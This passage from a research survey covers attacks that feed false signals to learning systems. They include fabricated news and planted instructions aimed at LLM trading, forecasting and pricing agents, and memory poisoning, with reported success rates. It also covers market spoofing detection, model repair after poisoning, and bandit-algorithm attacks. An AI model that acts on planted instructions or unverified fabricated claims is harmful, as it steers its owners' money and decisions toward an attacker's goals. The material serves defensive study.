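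The 2025 headline may have been an honest mistake. The Associated Press's *Bogus report on tariff pause briefly lifted markets* (2025) says its origin was unclear but that someone seems to have misinterpreted Hassett's comments. A trader who looked for a second source would have found several, all repeating one unconfirmed claim. PolitiFact reports that CNBC put a claim from X on screen, and that Reuters then published it and credited CNBC. According to Wealth Professional, the owner of a popular X account that spread the headline named Reuters as the source.

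People corrected both errors within half an hour. An LLM agent that reads the same headlines can trade on them within seconds.

### From text to a decision

A trading agent built on an LLM repeats a short loop. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, built a simple one that works like this:

1. A program collects a stock's recent prices and technical indicators, the agent's current position and buying power, and the latest news.
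2. The program puts all of this into one text, along with a trading policy, which in this case is to follow the trend and hold one position at a time.
3. The language model reads the text and returns an action (buy, sell or hold), a number of shares, and the prices at which to take a profit or limit a loss.
4. The program turns the answer into an order.

A forecasting agent searches for news about a question, then returns a probability or an expected price change, while a pricing agent returns a price. In both cases, the model receives the numbers and news as text and usually cannot check whether a reported event took place.

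Attackers can use text to mislead a language-model agent in two ways. In prompt injection, they plant an instruction in the text, such as an order to ignore the trading policy and buy a certain share. In information injection, they place a false claim among the evidence without an instruction.

A developer can teach an agent to ignore instructions in news articles, but this doesn't protect it from false claims, because the agent's job is to act on news. If an article falsely reports that police have arrested a company's chief executive and the agent sells the shares, it is doing what its owner asked.

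### Trading agents

Wang and Saxena compared the two kinds of attack in about 10,000 trading decisions on 15 US stocks, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Their attacker could only post text publicly. For each stock, they recorded the agent's decision based on genuine information, added the attacker's text, and counted a success if the action or the number of shares changed. Random variation doesn't explain the results, because 150 repeat runs without an attack produced no changes.

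| What the attacker added | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| False report of a specific event | 79% |
| Invented technical indicators | 65% |
| One false conclusion from several supposed sources | 62% |
| Misleading selection of evidence | 53% |
| Vague claim about market mood | 51% |
| **All false information** | **62%** |
| **Planted instructions** | **14%** |

The comparison between the two categories is imperfect. The misleading selections of evidence also told the agent to decide on that evidence alone, which is an instruction. The rate for false information is 64% without those selections. Some of the planted instructions tried to misuse tools that this agent didn't have, and the rate for instructions is 16% without those. The gap is about fourfold either way.

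Most successful attacks changed the action itself, such as from hold to sell. In a separate test with 22 kinds of false event, 87% of the changed decisions went exactly the way the attacker intended. For vague stories about market mood, the figure was 52%, so those stories changed the agent's decisions but did not reliably push them in the intended direction.

Invented indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent would otherwise have held, but only 12% when it was about to buy, probably because the genuine indicators already supported buying. False reports of events misled the agent in both situations. A firm that tests its agent only on days when the agent plans to buy could therefore greatly overestimate the agent's safety.

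Small changes of wording had a surprisingly large effect. A false report of a chief executive's arrest succeeded every time, but the same claim always failed when the researchers removed either the named source or the urgent wording. Each version ran only five times on a single stock, so the drop from 100% to 0% may not hold for other claims. If it does, defenders have a problem, because genuine breaking news also names sources and sounds urgent.

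The agent did take into account which company a report was about. False news about a different company changed its decision only 7% of the time. But a single false report still succeeded every time when mixed with 240 other headlines, although those were general economic news and none contradicted the false report.

Stronger models did better, but unevenly. The next table covers five of the most successful attacks on five stocks.

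| Model | False event reports | Invented indicators | Average over five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 20% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 60% | 45% |

GPT-4o could check invented indicators against the genuine ones in the same text, but it had nothing to check a false report of an arrest against. GPT-5 resisted such reports better than GPT-4o did, but it resisted the invented indicators less well. This difference is hard to explain and may be partly due to the small size of the test.

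In all the tests so far, the attacker's text carried an "adversarial" label, which no real attacker would add. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every labelled item. When the same items appeared unlabelled as the first headline in the feed, it changed its decision in 46% of trials. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in 60% to 72%. The items' position also changed, so the label may not account for the whole difference, but a labelled test can make a cautious model look immune.

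False news can also leave a trading agent worse off than having no news at all. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) replayed one month of prices for about 100 large US companies to an agent with $5,000. The agent earned 7.8% without news and 11.6% with genuine news, but 5.3% when the researchers mixed in coordinated false stories. A second agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, took smaller positions and earned 5.8% with false stories. Yan and colleagues conclude that its structure partly protected it, which is plausible, but they report no run of this agent with genuine news only, and it earned about 1% in their other undisturbed runs.

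### Forecasting agents

A forecasting agent searches for its own evidence, so an attacker has to get the agent to find a false article and believe it. Zhang and Stadie (2026) measured these two steps separately in *One Fabrication Is Enough*. They used 183 questions about stock returns and 308 prediction-market questions about sports, politics and the economy. For each question, another language model wrote a news report of an invented event, and the researchers searched the web to make sure no such event had happened.

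Belief was tested by placing the false article first among the five passages that a simple forecaster read. Of the forecasts that had originally contradicted the article, it reversed 82% on the stock questions and 74% on the prediction-market questions. The share reversed was highest for politics, at 88%, and lowest for sports, at 51%.

These models were much newer than those in the trading study. On the stock questions, the reversal rate was 75% for Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3 Flash, 83% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, 87% for GPT-5.6 and 97% for Grok 4.20.

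Some reversals would have happened without the false article. Many of the stock forecasts were close to zero, and running the forecaster again reversed 17% of them. The researchers also put a genuine article in the same position to see whether any new text would have the same effect. It changed 22% of the decisions on stock questions, compared with 64% for the false article, so most of the effect came from the invented event.

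The models could not verify events that happened after their training. When Zhang and Stadie showed them one passage at a time and asked whether it was fabricated, the models flagged 98% of the false articles but also 46% of the genuine ones. They rarely raised the possibility of fabrication when making forecasts. The simple forecaster cited the invented event as its reason in 95% of cases and expressed doubt about it in 6%.

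Contradictory evidence did not make the models more cautious either. With two false articles arguing for opposite directions, 31% of forecasts were too small to act on, compared with 68% when there was no false article. Most of the written explanations mentioned the conflict, but the forecasts still favored one direction.

#### Finding the article

Simple forecasters that searched once found the false article in only 2% to 15% of runs, depending on the search method. Larger systems search far more. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two of them from published descriptions. The AIA Forecaster, from the investment firm Bridgewater, uses ten agents, and a system that runs on xAI's Grok makes eight separate forecasts. Each agent or forecast can involve several searches. On the stock questions, at least one search found the article in 88% of the AIA Forecaster's runs and 90% of the Grok system's.

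Finding the article did not always change the final forecast, because each agent read about 22 passages and the systems averaged the results. These are the shares of opposing forecasts that switched when each system did its own searching:

| Questions | Single search | AIA Forecaster | Grok system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 33% | 33% | 41% |
| Sports | 16% | 22% | 26% |
| Politics | 31% | 63% | 74% |
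| Economics | 30% | 46% | 57% |

On stocks, the simple forecaster found the article in only 17% of runs, so most of its reversals were random variation and don't show that it is as vulnerable as the AIA Forecaster. The AIA Forecaster has a supervisor, a model that reads the ten forecasts and can override their average. When the researchers put the article into every agent's first search, the supervisor's output in 29% of runs included a note that the event appeared in only one report or that other coverage did not mention it. But its rules let it override the average only when it was highly confident, which happened in 10 of 300 runs.

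The rebuilt systems searched archives of about 3,000 to 4,500 passages. A false article on the open web would compete with far more, so the 90% figure could be too high for the deployed versions. But a larger archive may give little protection. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) added false articles to an archive of 17.4 million, and their forecasters still found them 84% of the time.

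Lu and Zhang tested small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on 500 questions whose answers were already known. One false article opposing a forecast moved it across the 50% line in 56% of cases, and ten articles did so in 89%. When the forecaster was run again without an attack, 12% of forecasts crossed the line.

It made no difference whether Lu and Zhang labelled the publisher as a major news agency or an obscure website. This seems to conflict with Wang and Saxena's finding that a false report fails without a named source, but both findings can hold if success depends on whether the text reads like confirmed news. Lu and Zhang's articles were full reports with quotes and figures, so they looked credible under any label, whereas Wang and Saxena's report was about 30 words long and had little besides a named source to make it credible.

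Invented events also seem to mislead agents more than small alterations to real news. In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) subtly changed news about Bitcoin, for example by altering figures or causes. Although 69% of the items their trading agent retrieved were false, only 27% of its decisions changed. Zhang and Stadie found that changing one fact in a real article reversed 32% of opposing forecasts, while an invented event reversed 74% on a similar set of questions.

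#### Why average accuracy hides the harm

A firm that tracks only its forecaster's average accuracy could miss the attack completely. Zhang and Stadie compared the stock forecasts with what prices later did:

| Stock questions | Right direction without the article | Right direction with it |
|---|---|---|
| Article turned out wrong (87 questions) | 50% | 15% |
| Article turned out right (96 questions) | 46% | 86% |
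| All (183 questions) | 48% | 52% |

The false articles were written before anyone knew the outcome, so about half of them pointed the right way by chance. The forecaster adopted these guesses, and its gains on the questions where the articles were right cancelled its losses on the rest. Its owner would see normal accuracy while placing bets that the attacker had chosen.

An attack can improve a forecaster's score. Lu and Zhang scored forecasts by the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. False articles arguing for "no" improved one forecaster's score from 0.250 to 0.217, because 85% of the questions resolved to "no" and the forecaster had been too optimistic. False articles arguing for "yes" worsened it to 0.451.

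### Pricing agents

In a market with several sellers, a false claim can also affect firms that never read it. Lee and Park measured this in simulated markets with an index of the firms' average profit:

profit index = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The competitive profit is what each firm earns when every firm sets its most profitable price given the others' prices. The monopoly profit is what each would earn if they set prices together to maximize their total profit. An index of 0 therefore means ordinary competition, 1 means a joint monopoly, and a negative number means the firms earn less than under competition.

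In the two-firm market, each unit costs $1.00 to make. The demand formula gives each firm a competitive profit of about 0.22 per round and a monopoly profit of about 0.34. If the firms break even, the index is about −1.95.

Lee and Park then added one sentence to the text that one firm's agent read. The sentence said that the market was stagnating and demand was weakening, although demand in the simulation had not changed.

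| Model | Index without the sentence | Index with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | −1.95 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | −1.88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.72 | −0.41 |

With GPT-4o, the firms lost almost all their profit, as much as if both had cut their price from about $1.66 to about $1.02. Some smaller open models did worse. The index for Gemma-2 9B fell from −0.15 to −3.84, which means the firms were selling far below cost.

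Extra text alone doesn't seem to explain this, because neutral sentences in the same position had much less effect in three of the smaller models. The direction of the effect can be hard to predict. A sentence about stabilizing conditions lowered GPT-4o-mini's index to −1.89, almost as far as the sentence about weak demand did, but hardly affected Claude Haiku 4.5. Larger models were not reliably safer. The sentence about weak demand still had a large effect on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

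The other firm's agent never received the sentence, but it responded to its rival's lower price by moving its own price 83% to 99% as much. If the first firm cut its price by 50 cents, the second would cut its price by about 42 to 50 cents.

This makes the attack a strange choice for a competitor, which would lose profit as well. It might make sense for a firm that can outlast its rival in a price war, but the simulations don't test whether any firm leaves the market. A large customer has a simpler motive, since it would pay less. Either attacker would need a way to alter what the agent reads, for example through a company that supplies its market commentary. In a real market, the commentary might also be true, and an agent would be sensible to cut its price after an accurate warning of weak demand.

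### False entries in memory

The trading agent in Wang and Saxena's tests makes each decision afresh, so a false report stops affecting it once the report leaves the feed. But many agents keep notes or records of past work, which can turn a decision-time attack into poisoning. Suppose an agent reads a false report that a company faces a fraud investigation, sells the shares, and saves a note to avoid the company. The publisher withdraws the report an hour later, but the agent reads its note the next morning and still doesn't buy.

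*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes how an agent can save false information from its tools during normal work. It also notes that one earlier attack was unrealistic because the agent had to store the same text hundreds of times, which a simple duplicate check would have stopped.

Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *MemForm*, tested how memories go wrong in agents that ran on six recent models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They gave each agent either a clean history or an altered one, let it form its memory, and then asked both versions the same question. They counted only questions that the agent had answered as intended with no memory and with the clean one. The agents proved vulnerable to five kinds of change:

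- writing false content directly into memory
- replacing some genuine records with fabricated ones
- removing the context that showed when a lesson applied
- keeping a misleading selection of genuine records
- changing the order in which the agent processed the records

The last three need no false records. For example, a pricing agent that remembers only the weeks when discounts worked may discount too often, even though every week in its memory happened. Deleting fabricated records would not help it. However, Pan and colleagues controlled the selection and order of the records, which an outsider may not be able to do to a deployed agent.

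Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich (2026) found in *MemoryDojo* that all five memory systems they tested could carry a planted instruction from one session into later ones, though the effects varied widely between systems. Planted instructions worked poorly on Wang and Saxena's trading agent, so false claims may be the bigger danger for agents of that kind, but no study has yet compared the two directly in memory.

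*TradeTrap* gives a rough idea of the cost. Yan and colleagues added false trades to the files in which two agents kept their positions. Over one month, this reduced one agent's return from 7.8% to 1.9% and the other's from 1.0% to −0.2%. The attack requires write access to the agent's files, which is much harder to get than an account on X. One-month returns are also a noisy measure. When the researchers instead made it appear to the first agent that it held none of a certain share, it kept buying more, and its return rose to 9.8% because the share's price went up.

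### Many agents reading one feed

None of these studies shows an attacker making money. Wang and Saxena come closest, with a two-month simulation on six stocks in which the agent had $10,000 and could borrow another $10,000. The attacker controlled what the agent bought or sold, but whether the agent lost money depended on how prices then moved. Repeated false good news left the agent $1,309 better off on average than it would have been without the attack, mostly because one stock rose sharply. Repeated false bad news cost it $309.

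To profit, the attacker would have to trade too. Each false item led the agent to place orders worth about $16,000. Wang and Saxena roughly estimate that an attacker who traded ahead of those orders could make $10 per agent. If 1,000 agents read the same post and reacted alike, they would place $16 million of orders, and the attacker could make about $10,000. That profit is small relative to the orders, but the post costs almost nothing.

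Wang and Saxena worry that agents would react alike, because many of them read the same feeds and run on a few similar models. Human traders disagree about news, so when some rush to sell, others are willing to buy. If thousands of agents all sold within seconds, there might be too few buyers, and the price could fall much further than the false news alone would justify.

Wang and Saxena's own results give some reason to doubt that agents would be so uniform. Attacks succeeded 70% of the time against an agent set to trade aggressively and 28% against one set to be cautious, and success also depended on whether the agent was about to buy. Real customers will choose different settings and hold different shares. Brokers such as Robinhood have begun to let customers connect AI agents to their accounts, but Wang and Saxena know of no published estimate of how many automated readers a false post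 would reach. Their simulation also leaves out the effect of the agents' own orders on prices, so it can't show how far prices would fall.

Newer models may also behave differently. The trading and pricing results come mainly from older or cheaper models, and the forecasting study did not include the strongest models available in December 2026. But its results for GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 suggest that the weakness has persisted across several generations.

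False news was profitable before LLM agents existed. Zhang and Stadie cite a 2015 case in which someone filed a false takeover offer for the cosmetics company Avon on the US regulator's website. Avon's shares rose 20%, and the regulator later froze the scheme's profits.

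## Detecting false signals and undoing what was learned from them

A defender who relies on detection has five things to do, in this order:

1. Choose what to flag, such as single orders, accounts, websites or whole days.
2. Set a threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alarm.
3. Decide what happens to a flagged signal.
4. Repair whatever the learner has already learned from false signals.
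5. Test the defence against an attacker who adapts to it.

What a firm flags limits its later choices. If it flags whole days instead of single orders, it can't ignore one order without discarding the whole day's data. A detector that flags a false order only after it is cancelled can still keep it out of the stored data, but a trading algorithm may already have acted on it.

### How spoofing detectors work

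The simplest detector flags large orders that traders cancel, but it works badly because traders cancel nearly all orders. Size alone is also misleading, as Li, Polukarov and Ventre (2023) found in *Detecting Financial Market Manipulation with Statistical Physics Tools*. In one hour of the LUNA cryptocurrency's crash in May 2022, a search for unusually large orders picked out two bids, at $0.01 and $0.11, that few traders would react to because the market price was above $2.

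The researchers did better by multiplying each order's size by a measure of how close its price was to the market, then looking for sudden jumps in the result at prices a moderate distance from the best price. This method found a bid for about 112,000 LUNA at $1.62, which its owner cancelled after 58 seconds. The bid looks like spoofing, though nobody has confirmed it.

Tao, Day and colleagues (2020), in *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading*, started from the spoofer's profit instead. Their spoofer is a buyer who places a false sell order. In their model this can pay only if

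2ρμw × i(1 − i) > ρQ + ν.

The left side is what a small false order gains by moving the price, and the right side is what it risks.

- i is the imbalance, measured here as the bids' share of all waiting orders, with some price levels counting for more than others.
- ρ is the number of shares the spoofer wants, divided by the number on offer at each price.
- μ is how many ticks the price moves, on average, when the imbalance is at its extreme.
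- w is the weight of the false order's price level in the imbalance.
- Q is the chance that another trader fills the false order, and ν is the expected loss per share from that, in ticks.

Suppose ρ and μ are both 1, w is 0.2, Q is 0.03 and ν is 0.04. In a balanced book, where i is 0.5, the left side is 0.10 and the right side is 0.07, so spoofing pays. If bids make up only 20% of the book, the left side falls to 0.064 and spoofing doesn't pay, because the price is already likely to fall and a false sell order adds little.

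After buying, the spoofer must cancel the false sell order, and the detector looks for the resulting change in imbalance. Suppose the book holds 500 shares on each side, all with equal weight. A false sell order for 500 shares lowers the imbalance from 0.50 to 0.33. When the spoofer buys and cancels the order, the imbalance returns to about 0.50. The detector compares the imbalance just before and just after each purchase. Over roughly the last 100 purchases, it checks whether the "before" figures look more like the stock's long-run pattern or the pattern the model predicts under spoofing, given the "after" figures.

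Tao and colleagues ran this test on ten Toronto stocks and got few alarms, except on TD, a busy stock that set off many. Most of TD's alarms came when, according to the inequality, spoofing would have been unprofitable. They had no record of when spoofing occurred, so it is unknown how many alarms were right or how many spoofs the test missed. The method also assumes that a stock's long-run pattern is free of spoofing, so daily spoofing would become part of the stock's normal pattern.

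A neural network can look for patterns that nobody has written as a formula, but it needs labelled examples. *Detecting and Triaging Spoofing using Temporal Convolutional Networks* (Kularatnam and Stathaki, 2024) uses a rule-based program to label moments in the order book as buy-side spoofing, sell-side spoofing or neither. Its network scans a sequence for patterns over progressively longer stretches of time. The input is ten successive snapshots of the book, each with the prices and quantities at 30 levels on both sides. The data cover five securities on five US exchanges.

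The network was right 91% of the time when every example was a supposed spoof and it only had to name the side. When neutral examples were added, accuracy was still 86%, but the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of cases caught, fell from 80 to 46. A trading firm faces this harder task, because most of what it sees is neutral. The labels came from rules, so these scores measure agreement with the rules, not success at finding real spoofers. Kularatnam and Stathaki propose that experts review the flagged moments and that the system then rank new alarms by their resemblance to the confirmed cases.

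Both detectors monitor one order book at a time. Fabre and Challet, whose method scores each order as it arrives, found that large bitcoin orders also shifted the predicted price of ether. A spoofer could therefore place the false order in one market and the genuine order in another, and a detector monitoring only the second market would miss the false order.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a market receives 1,000,000 orders, of which 1,000 are spoofs. A detector catches 95% of the spoofs and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine orders. It raises 950 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are right. Genuine orders are so common that even 1% of them far outnumber the spoofs.

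A stricter threshold helps a great deal, if the detector can still catch 95% of the spoofs:

| Genuine orders wrongly flagged | False alarms | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 950 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 950 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 950 | 90% |

In practice a stricter threshold also misses more spoofs, so the last row is hard to reach.

Published results can look much better than this because the test data contain too many spoofs. *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning* (Lin and Yang, 2025) used Nasdaq data with artificial spoofs inserted to make up 5% of the test orders. The best detector caught 95% of the spoofs, and 40% of its alarms were right. Those figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 7.5% of the genuine orders. If only one order in 1,000 were a spoof, about 1% of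 its alarms would be right.

Tests on real cases are rare. *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* (Chen and Hybinette, 2026) tested detectors against an order in which India's securities regulator listed days of alleged manipulation in index options. The order is interim and contested. The best detector flagged 41 of the 209 trading days in 2024, including all ten on the regulator's list, so at least 24% of its alarms were right. The true share may be higher, because the regulator had examined only the 30 most profitable days and could have missed others. But two of the highest-scoring unlisted days coincided with India's general-election results, which would likely have moved prices sharply even without manipulation.

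### What to do with a flagged signal

Spoofing alarms can be useful to a learner even when 91% of them are false. If a trading algorithm ignores all 10,940 flagged orders, it avoids 95% of the spoofs and loses only 1% of the genuine orders. But if an exchange accused the trader behind each flagged order, about 91% of the accusations would be false.

For a learner, ignoring a flagged signal is worthwhile if

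p × cost of believing a false signal > (1 − p) × cost of ignoring a genuine one,

where p is the chance that the flagged signal is false. With p at 9%, believing a spoof must cost more than about 10.5 times as much as ignoring a genuine order. That may be true of a small firm that trades on every jump in the book. It is less likely for a firm that needs to know about large genuine orders, because a spoofing detector will tend to flag those, and losing them costs more than the 1% suggests.

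Stronger responses need more evidence. A second test with the same error rates, applied only to the flagged orders, would leave about 900 spoofs and 100 genuine orders, so 90% of the remaining alarms would be correct. This result holds only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. An honest market maker whose habits set off one detector will probably set off a similar one too.

*Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets* (2026) recommends grading the evidence behind each alert. Unusual trades can justify a review, but a finding of spoofing requires records of who placed, changed and cancelled the orders. Chen and Hybinette likewise use their detector's output to prioritise cases for review, not as a verdict.

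The same distinction applies outside trading. An ad bidder can immediately give less weight to a suspicious website, while the bidder's owner checks the evidence before demanding a refund. Filters on the text that AI agents read raise further problems, which a later section covers.

### Repairing the model

Some false signals will get through, and the learner will have changed its estimates by the time anyone notices. A firm can limit this by quarantining new data, or storing it separately until it can be checked. The right delay depends on how long it takes to find out whether a signal was true. A company that offers a 14-day free trial learns after two weeks which users pay, and a hotel learns on the day of arrival which guests turn up.

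A longer quarantine makes the learner slower to detect real changes. One compromise is to let quarantined data change today's bids by a limited amount, say 10%, but keep the data out of the permanent records until they pass the check.

A firm has to remove false signals that have already reached its records. Google's data exclusion tool lets advertisers do this for its ad bidder by choosing dates to exclude. Those dates must cover the affected clicks, which can come days before the conversions. If fake sign-ups arrived from Wednesday to Friday, and sign-ups can follow a click by up to two days, the affected clicks may go back to Monday.

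Excluding whole days also discards the genuine data from those days. In the earlier example of two websites, excluding the first week would leave the bidder with no data, so it would again offer $1.00 a click on both. Removing only the 45 fake sign-ups would give an estimated rate of 0.5% for the fraudulent site and the correct bid of $0.25. To do that, the advertiser needs its own record of each conversion and a bidder that accepts corrections to individual conversions.

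Cleaning the records may not be enough either, because some models adjust their previous estimate instead of recalculating it. Suppose each day's estimate is 90% of the previous day's estimate plus 10% of the rate in the new data. If the fraud has pushed the estimate for the site to 5%, then after ten days of honest data it will still be about 2.1%, and the bid will be $1.03. Rolling the model back is faster:

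1. Find out when the false signals began, which may be long before anyone noticed them.
2. Restore the last copy of the model saved before that date.
3. Remove or correct the false signals in the data collected since.
4. Retrain the restored model on the remaining data.
5. Check its predictions against something expensive to fake, such as paid sales.

To restore a model to a version from before the attack, the firm must have saved dated copies of both the model and its data. If the oldest copy is from last week and the attack began last month, the firm must retrain from the beginning.

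Some genuine data also need attention, such as the sales a shop made at $8 because of a rival's false quote. A model that accounts for price can still learn from them, but one that only counts sales will overestimate sales at the usual $10. The learner should also retry options it rejected during the attack.

### Signs of a slow attack

An attacker who adds false signals gradually can avoid any alarm that looks for sudden changes. Suppose a website adds a few more fake sign-ups each month:

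| Month | Recorded sign-ups | Customers who paid | Share who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| 2 | 440 | 80 | 18% |
| 3 | 484 | 80 | 17% |
| 4 | 532 | 80 | 15% |

An alarm set to go off when sign-ups rise by 20% in a month will miss a slower rise, even one that reaches 33% in total. The bidder will predict more and more conversions while paid sales stay flat. To catch this, the firm should compare each month with a fixed period that it has checked, rather than with the month before.

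Other signs are worth watching for:

- The learner's errors mostly go in one direction, whereas ordinary noise would produce errors in both.
- One website, account or region takes a growing share of spending but not of paid sales.
- The learner's estimates drift away from those of a second model trained only on signals that are expensive to fake.
- A small part of the budget, left on last year's bids, starts to bring in more paid sales per dollar than the rest.

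All of these can have innocent causes. A new advertisement might attract people who want a free trial and never intend to pay. Contacting a random sample of recent users is a quick way to check whether they are real. If the extra 132 sign-ups in month 4 are fake, a sample of 50 should contain about 12 invented people.

### Attackers who adapt

A detector that performs well against past attacks may fail once attackers learn how it works. Wang and Wellman (2020) simulated this contest in *Market Manipulation*. Their spoofer bought shares, placed large false bids to raise the price, and then sold. They trained a detector to distinguish the spoofer's orders from those of an honest market maker. A neural network then rewrote the spoofer's orders to resemble the market maker's while changing them as little as possible. Wang and Wellman retrained the detector on the rewritten orders and repeated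 the process, for three rounds in all.

| Spoofer | Caught by the previous detector | Caught after retraining | Effect on price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 100% | 1.00 | 411 |
| Round 1 | 0.6% | 100% | 0.50 | 362 |
| Round 2 | 0% | 100% | 0.30 | 310 |
| Round 3 | 0% | 100% | 0.22 | 303 |

Each retrained detector caught every order stream it had trained on and none, or almost none, of the next version. A firm that saw only the 100% scores would badly overestimate its protection.

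But the first disguise used to evade the detector halved the spoofer's effect on the price, and later ones weakened it further. Other traders also filled the disguised orders more often, which a spoofer wants to avoid. A trader who made the same genuine trades without false orders earned 324, so by the second round spoofing was no longer the more profitable choice. A detector can therefore protect a learner even when it catches nobody, if avoiding it forces attackers to send weaker signals.

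Wang and Wellman caution that a cleverer attacker might lose less of its effect on the price, because theirs tried to keep its orders similar to the original ones rather than directly preserve that effect. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used an automated search to optimize the attacker's gain directly in a simulated market. The search found strategies that set off none of the study's fixed detection rules and kept roughly half to four-fifths of the gain from an undisguised attack. Evading simple rules may therefore weaken an attack much less than evading a detector that keeps learning, though the two studies used different markets and measures.

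### How to test a defence fairly

Tests of a defence should use an attacker that adapts to that defence. Nandi and colleagues also trained a detector on examples of manipulation, and it flagged all 2,400 test sessions that the fixed rules had missed. This doesn't establish how well the detector would work against an attacker adapting to it, because the search was designed to avoid the fixed rules, not the detector, and the detector had trained on strategies of the same general kind.

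The attacker should also adapt to the test conditions. When the researchers replayed some of the successful strategies on real share prices, which move more sharply than the simulated ones, the fixed rules caught them in more than half of the sessions. When the researchers searched again for strategies using real prices, the rules caught them in only 10% to 13% of sessions.

Two defences are comparable only at the same false positive rate, the share of genuine signals that a defence wrongly blocks or discounts. Suppose attacks succeed 5% of the time against defence A and 12% of the time against defence B, but A flags 4% of genuine signals and B flags 1%. Attacks may succeed less often against A only because it flags more signals of every kind. The tester should raise A's threshold until A also flags 1% of genuine signals, then let the attacker adapt again. If attacks now succeed 30% of the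 time against A, B is the better defence at a 1% false positive rate.

The threshold must be fixed before the test begins, as it was in Chen and Hybinette's study. Otherwise the tester can choose a threshold that happens to suit the test data.

An average false positive rate can hide harm to one group. Nandi and colleagues set their trained detector's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of honest sessions in the training data. In new sessions it flagged 3% of honest ones overall, but every false alarm fell on one large market maker, which it flagged 15% of the time. A learner that discounted orders from the flagged sessions would lose information from one of the market's most important traders.

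Counting alarms can also mislead a tester. Suppose an exchange rejects any order that would bring a trader's waiting orders on one side above twice the market's usual depth, and a detector raises an alarm at three times that depth. The detector will never go off, however much manipulation occurs below the exchange's limit. The tester should run the same attack with and without the defence, and measure how far the learner's decisions move and how much money it loses.

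## Choosing a learning rule that a few false observations cannot steer

Some learning rules limit the damage from false signals that no detector catches. The simplest example is the median, or middle value. Suppose a forecaster has nine genuine demand readings of 100 and one fake reading of 500. The mean is 140, but the median is 100. If the attacker raises the fake reading to 5,000, the mean rises to 590 and the median stays at 100.

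The median fails once fake readings outnumber genuine ones. Adding ten fake readings of 500 to the nine genuine ones moves it to 500. Submitting those ten is expensive if each must come from a paying customer, but cheap if one attacker can open ten free accounts.

A minority of fakes can also move the median a little if the genuine readings vary. Suppose the nine genuine readings run from 80 to 120 in steps of 5. Adding three fake readings of 500 raises the median from 100 to 107.5 and the mean from 100 to 200.

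If readings follow a bell curve and nobody cheats, the median needs about 57% more of them than the mean to be equally precise. It is also useless for single clicks, because if only 2% lead to a sale, the median number of sales per click is zero on good and bad websites alike. An ad bidder could instead calculate each day's conversion rate and take the median of those. This would protect it from a fraudster who fakes sales on three days out of fourteen, but not from one who does so every day.

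### Why learners that experiment are fragile

Learners such as ad bidders get data only on the options they choose. The standard model for this is the bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. The learner's regret is how much less it earned than it would have by always choosing the single option that turned out best. Suppose advertisement A earns a shop $0.20 per visitor and B earns $0.10. If the shop shows B to 300 of its 1,000 visitors and A to the rest, it earns $170 instead of $200, a regret of $30.

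Two common algorithms handle this differently. Epsilon-greedy usually picks the option with the best average so far and occasionally picks one at random. The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm picks the option with the highest score, where

score = average reward so far + √(log T ÷ η).

Here T is the total number of rounds, η is how often the learner has tried the option, and log is the natural logarithm. The second term gives a bonus to options the learner has rarely tried.

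With uncorrupted data, the regret of such algorithms grows only as fast as log T, because they soon choose options that look poor only rarely. This also makes them easy to mislead, because a good option that looks poor gets few new results to correct the mistake, like the website that the ad bidder rejected. An attacker only has to spoil the first few results for the best option, and then the few later ones when the learner tries it again.

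*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) shows how little an attacker has to change rewards to steer a learner. The attacker sees each choice and its reward, and can change the reward before the learner receives it. To make the learner pick a certain poor option, the attacker lowers the other options' rewards just enough to keep their averages below that option's. The total change required grows only as fast as log T, where T is the number of rounds, so an attack over 100 million rounds requires roughly twice as much change as one over 10,000. Raising the poor option's rewards instead would require far more, because the attacker would have to change the reward in almost every round.

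In one simulation, an epsilon-greedy learner under attack chose the worse of two options in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without the attack. A UCB learner under attack chose the worse option in all but two of 10 million rounds. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) further reduced the total change to rewards needed to steer UCB, to the order of √(log T) over T rounds, and proved that no attacker can do much better.

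Few market participants could intercept a learner's rewards like this. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, studied an attacker who can only add fake records, each within the normal range. Suppose a restaurant averages 4.5 stars over 100 reviews, and the attacker wants its average to be no higher than 3, safely below that of a rival. The number of one-star reviews this takes is

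(4.5 − 3) ÷ (3 − 1) × 100 = 75.

After that, a UCB learner will hardly ever recommend the restaurant. Zeng and colleagues proved that such attacks also work on the epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling algorithms, and that an attacker limited to small batches can succeed by adding them periodically. However, if the rival's own average is close to one star, no number of one-star reviews can push the better restaurant's average safely below it.

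### Running learners at several speeds

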